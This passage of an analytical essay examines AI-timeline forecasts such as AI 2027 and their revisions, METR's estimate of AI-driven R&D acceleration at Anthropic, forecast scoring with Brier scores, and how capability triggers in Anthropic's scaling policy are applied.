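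In the original scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly than in the scenario.

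### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of those models extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

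If the first doubling takes *T* months, an endless series of doublings then takes

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting time horizon hardly affects this date, because twenty doublings take about 44 months and forty take about 49. If AI could only do tasks a million times shorter than it really can, the predicted date would be about five months later. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the past data poorly, and didn't want people to base major life decisions on models like this one.

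Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he still thought accelerating growth was plausible. Somebody who can do a one-year project probably needs few new skills to do a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure. The model's forecast also depends little on the data, since very different starting data give nearly the same date.

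By the end of 2025 the group had replaced this model with a new one and moved its dates back by a year or more.

### Grading the scenario's first year

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. The overall pace was 65%, meaning that the world took a year to cover about eight months of the scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

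The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Some inputs also changed quickly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone from the scenario's side pointed out that company valuations had scored 44% at the time of the grading but were roughly on schedule a few months later.

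The group scored its own predictions, but they were precise enough to score, and it published a result that suggested its scenario was too fast.

### Earlier dates in April, little change in August

By April, AI had improved faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and results for three new models. The group had previously thought the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. If an automated coder is ten doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it 15 months closer.

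Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs. He had required AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he changed this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement takes about 1.6 fewer doublings of the time horizon to reach, which shortens his forecast by roughly six months. This part of the revision rested on his impression of a model, while another part came from measurements that anyone could check.

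In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that didn't depend on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

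The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, figures that METR said were probably too low. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and one of 1.2 gives May 2029.

The group found it encouraging that its old method, uplift and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. It also raised its estimate of real-world progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But its members' forecasts still covered very wide ranges, and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

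### METR's report on Anthropic

METR, which tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

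The main public evidence of acceleration was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw nothing that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

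Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relayed METR's further cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In informal polls, some staff thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity differs from the company's productivity.

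Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster too. Mother Jones reported that critics also doubted METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

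These are good reasons for a wide margin of error, but weaker reasons to think METR exaggerated. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Anthropic had mixed motives about the result because it had called for the industry to slow down but was also preparing to sell shares.

### How a factor of two became 2027

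Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. One way to get this number is to raise the total acceleration (2) to the power of AI's share (0.8), which gives about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, 2.4 at the top, and 1.3 for the estimate that included other companies. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, a range that includes the two lower figures.

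Speeding up progress 1.7-fold also takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because researchers need computers to run experiments. A programmer who writes the code in half the time may still wait just as long for the result.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI raised their productivity gave mid-2028. These estimates agree fairly well, but several depend on data from the same company, so they could all be wrong together.

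The group also returned to its main model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Their median date was February 2027, three months later. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because the acceleration had then been building for longer. Few simulations met the first condition, since the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. The February date therefore comes from a few unusual simulations in a model whose forecast had just proved far off.

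### What the surprise should do to trust in the model

Suppose an observer was 80% confident in the model before November, and thinks that a better one would have given a speed-up this large a 30% chance. If the model gave it 4%, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.35.

But she has only read METR's estimate of the speed-up, which might be too high. Suppose METR would certainly report such a figure if the speed-up were real, and would report it 15% of the time if it weren't. The chance of seeing the report is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.15, or about 18%, under the model, and about 41% under the better alternative. Her confidence in the model therefore falls only to about 65%.

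The redactions therefore affect both how sure she should be of the speed-up and how far she should move away from the model. If the evidence were public and convincing, she would have reason to abandon it. With the redactions, she should trust the model less and look for other evidence.

The speed-up, if real, is a reason to expect AI at earlier dates. Lower trust in the model is not by itself such a reason, but the model's failure does justify a wider range in both directions, because whatever it got wrong about 2026 could also affect what it implies about 2027. The authors looked for the cause of the failure but described that analysis as highly preliminary.

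### Evidence from other companies

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its index of capabilities had risen steadily, and AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been using a looser standard than the October report, or the situation may have changed since October.

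In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Benchmarks have to use tasks that a computer can mark, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

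Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures, so his argument can't rule out a speed-up there. The forecast only requires one company to build a superhuman AI researcher. But if the same tools produce a large speed-up at one laboratory and no detectable speed-up at another, the difference may come from how the laboratories measure it.

### Keeping score

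The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Under this score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. A simple count of hits doesn't reward honesty in this way. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It deserves credit for publishing the misses, but readers can't judge its 48% hit rate without knowing how likely each prediction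 was.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for predictions about catastrophic risks and shorter-term events. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions. The institute checked the short-term predictions in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. As single forecasts, those figures have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts did better but were still badly wrong.

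Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of that question and three AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The results are therefore a reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but we can't tell from them who is right about the danger.

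More recent results support the same conclusion. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, followed by AI experts and Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. But these forecasts are far from independent tests, because they all concern one fast-moving trend. If progress had stalled in 2025, the ranking might have been reversed.

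The November forecast will be hard to score. A forecaster who gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 will score 0.16 if it does and 0.36 if it doesn't. One who gives it 45% will score 0.30 or 0.20. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about which forecaster is better. The milestone also depends on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test that preference. If companies deliberately slow down, as the forecasters want, the forecast's condition fails and it can't be scored. A milestone that outsiders will be able to observe, such as the share of research projects that a company runs without human direction, could avoid some of these problems.

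### Whether revisions led to better decisions

The group revised its forecasts often, as did the most accurate forecasters that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and it moved its dates in both directions. But its last revision was large. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030. Three months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

The largest changes in spending don't match the revisions. During 2025, while the group was moving its dates later, Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety and 80,000 Hours shifted most of its effort to AI. In August 2026, when the group reported little change, Coefficient Giving committed more to AI safety in a month than in all of the previous year. Only the November appeals to individuals closely followed a revision. This suggests that funders weren't adjusting their spending to the group's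 median, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the group, since they have other forecasts to consult and other reasons to spend.

That was probably sensible, because in Cook's model a funder gained very little by adjusting its schedule after a moderate change in belief, and the revisions before November moved medians by a year or two within distributions that spanned decades.

Individuals have more to lose by following each revision. Suppose someone changed jobs in December 2025 because the forecast dates moved later, in April 2026 because they moved earlier, and again in November. Zabel allows three months for each switch, so this person would lose nine months of work in little more than a year.

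She can avoid this by switching only when she thinks one outcome is well over 50% likely. Suppose she has 24 months of work left. Fast projects achieve 30% more than slow ones if AI comes early, and slow projects achieve 30% more if it comes late. If switching took no time, she would choose fast projects whenever she thought early arrival was more likely than not. If it takes three months, she should leave a slow project only when she puts the chance of early arrival above 76%, and a fast one only when she puts it below 24%. She should not switch if her forecast moves from 40% to 60% and back. She also has reason to wait because it may change again.

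These thresholds apply to people who already have useful work. Someone choosing a first job has no losses from switching to make up, so they can simply use the latest forecast.

Forecasters can also make revisions less disruptive by stating in advance what would cause one, so that people who plan around a forecast know what kind of news should make them reconsider. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted Anthropic's survey result. The productivity claim would be true in the strong sense if the company valued its AI tools as much as having four hours of each employee's time for every hour it has now. The author thought this very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

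### Acting on what AI can do

Companies can also use a capability level instead of a date as the trigger for safety measures, much like the limit on closures of the Thames Barrier. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of several such policies in the industry. The policy promised stronger protections once Anthropic's models reached specified levels of dangerous capability.

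One of these triggers worked in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, after evaluators found that it might help a novice build a biological weapon. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had originally promised to define the next level, including the warning signs to test for, before reaching Level 3, and hadn't published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could rewrite a trigger as its models approached it.

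The trigger for automated research has been harder to apply. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating its research was very low, and found that the company had not supported it adequately. In its next public report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

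In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' investigation, went further in November, judging that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

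Engineers can count how often the Thames Barrier closes, but a research speed-up has to be estimated, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a company that sets its threshold at 2 can argue in good faith that it hasn't crossed it, and a company that would rather not act can make the same argument. Anthropic could reduce the problem by basing the threshold on something it can count, or by committing to act when an outside evaluator thinks a crossing is plausible. The second option would produce more false alarms, so it suits precautions that are easy to reverse, such as a short delay before training the next model.

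Measurement also takes time. METR published its view of the July 15 models sixteen weeks later, on November 5. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made progress in those sixteen weeks that would previously have taken about seven months, before outsiders learned whether the early warning had been triggered.
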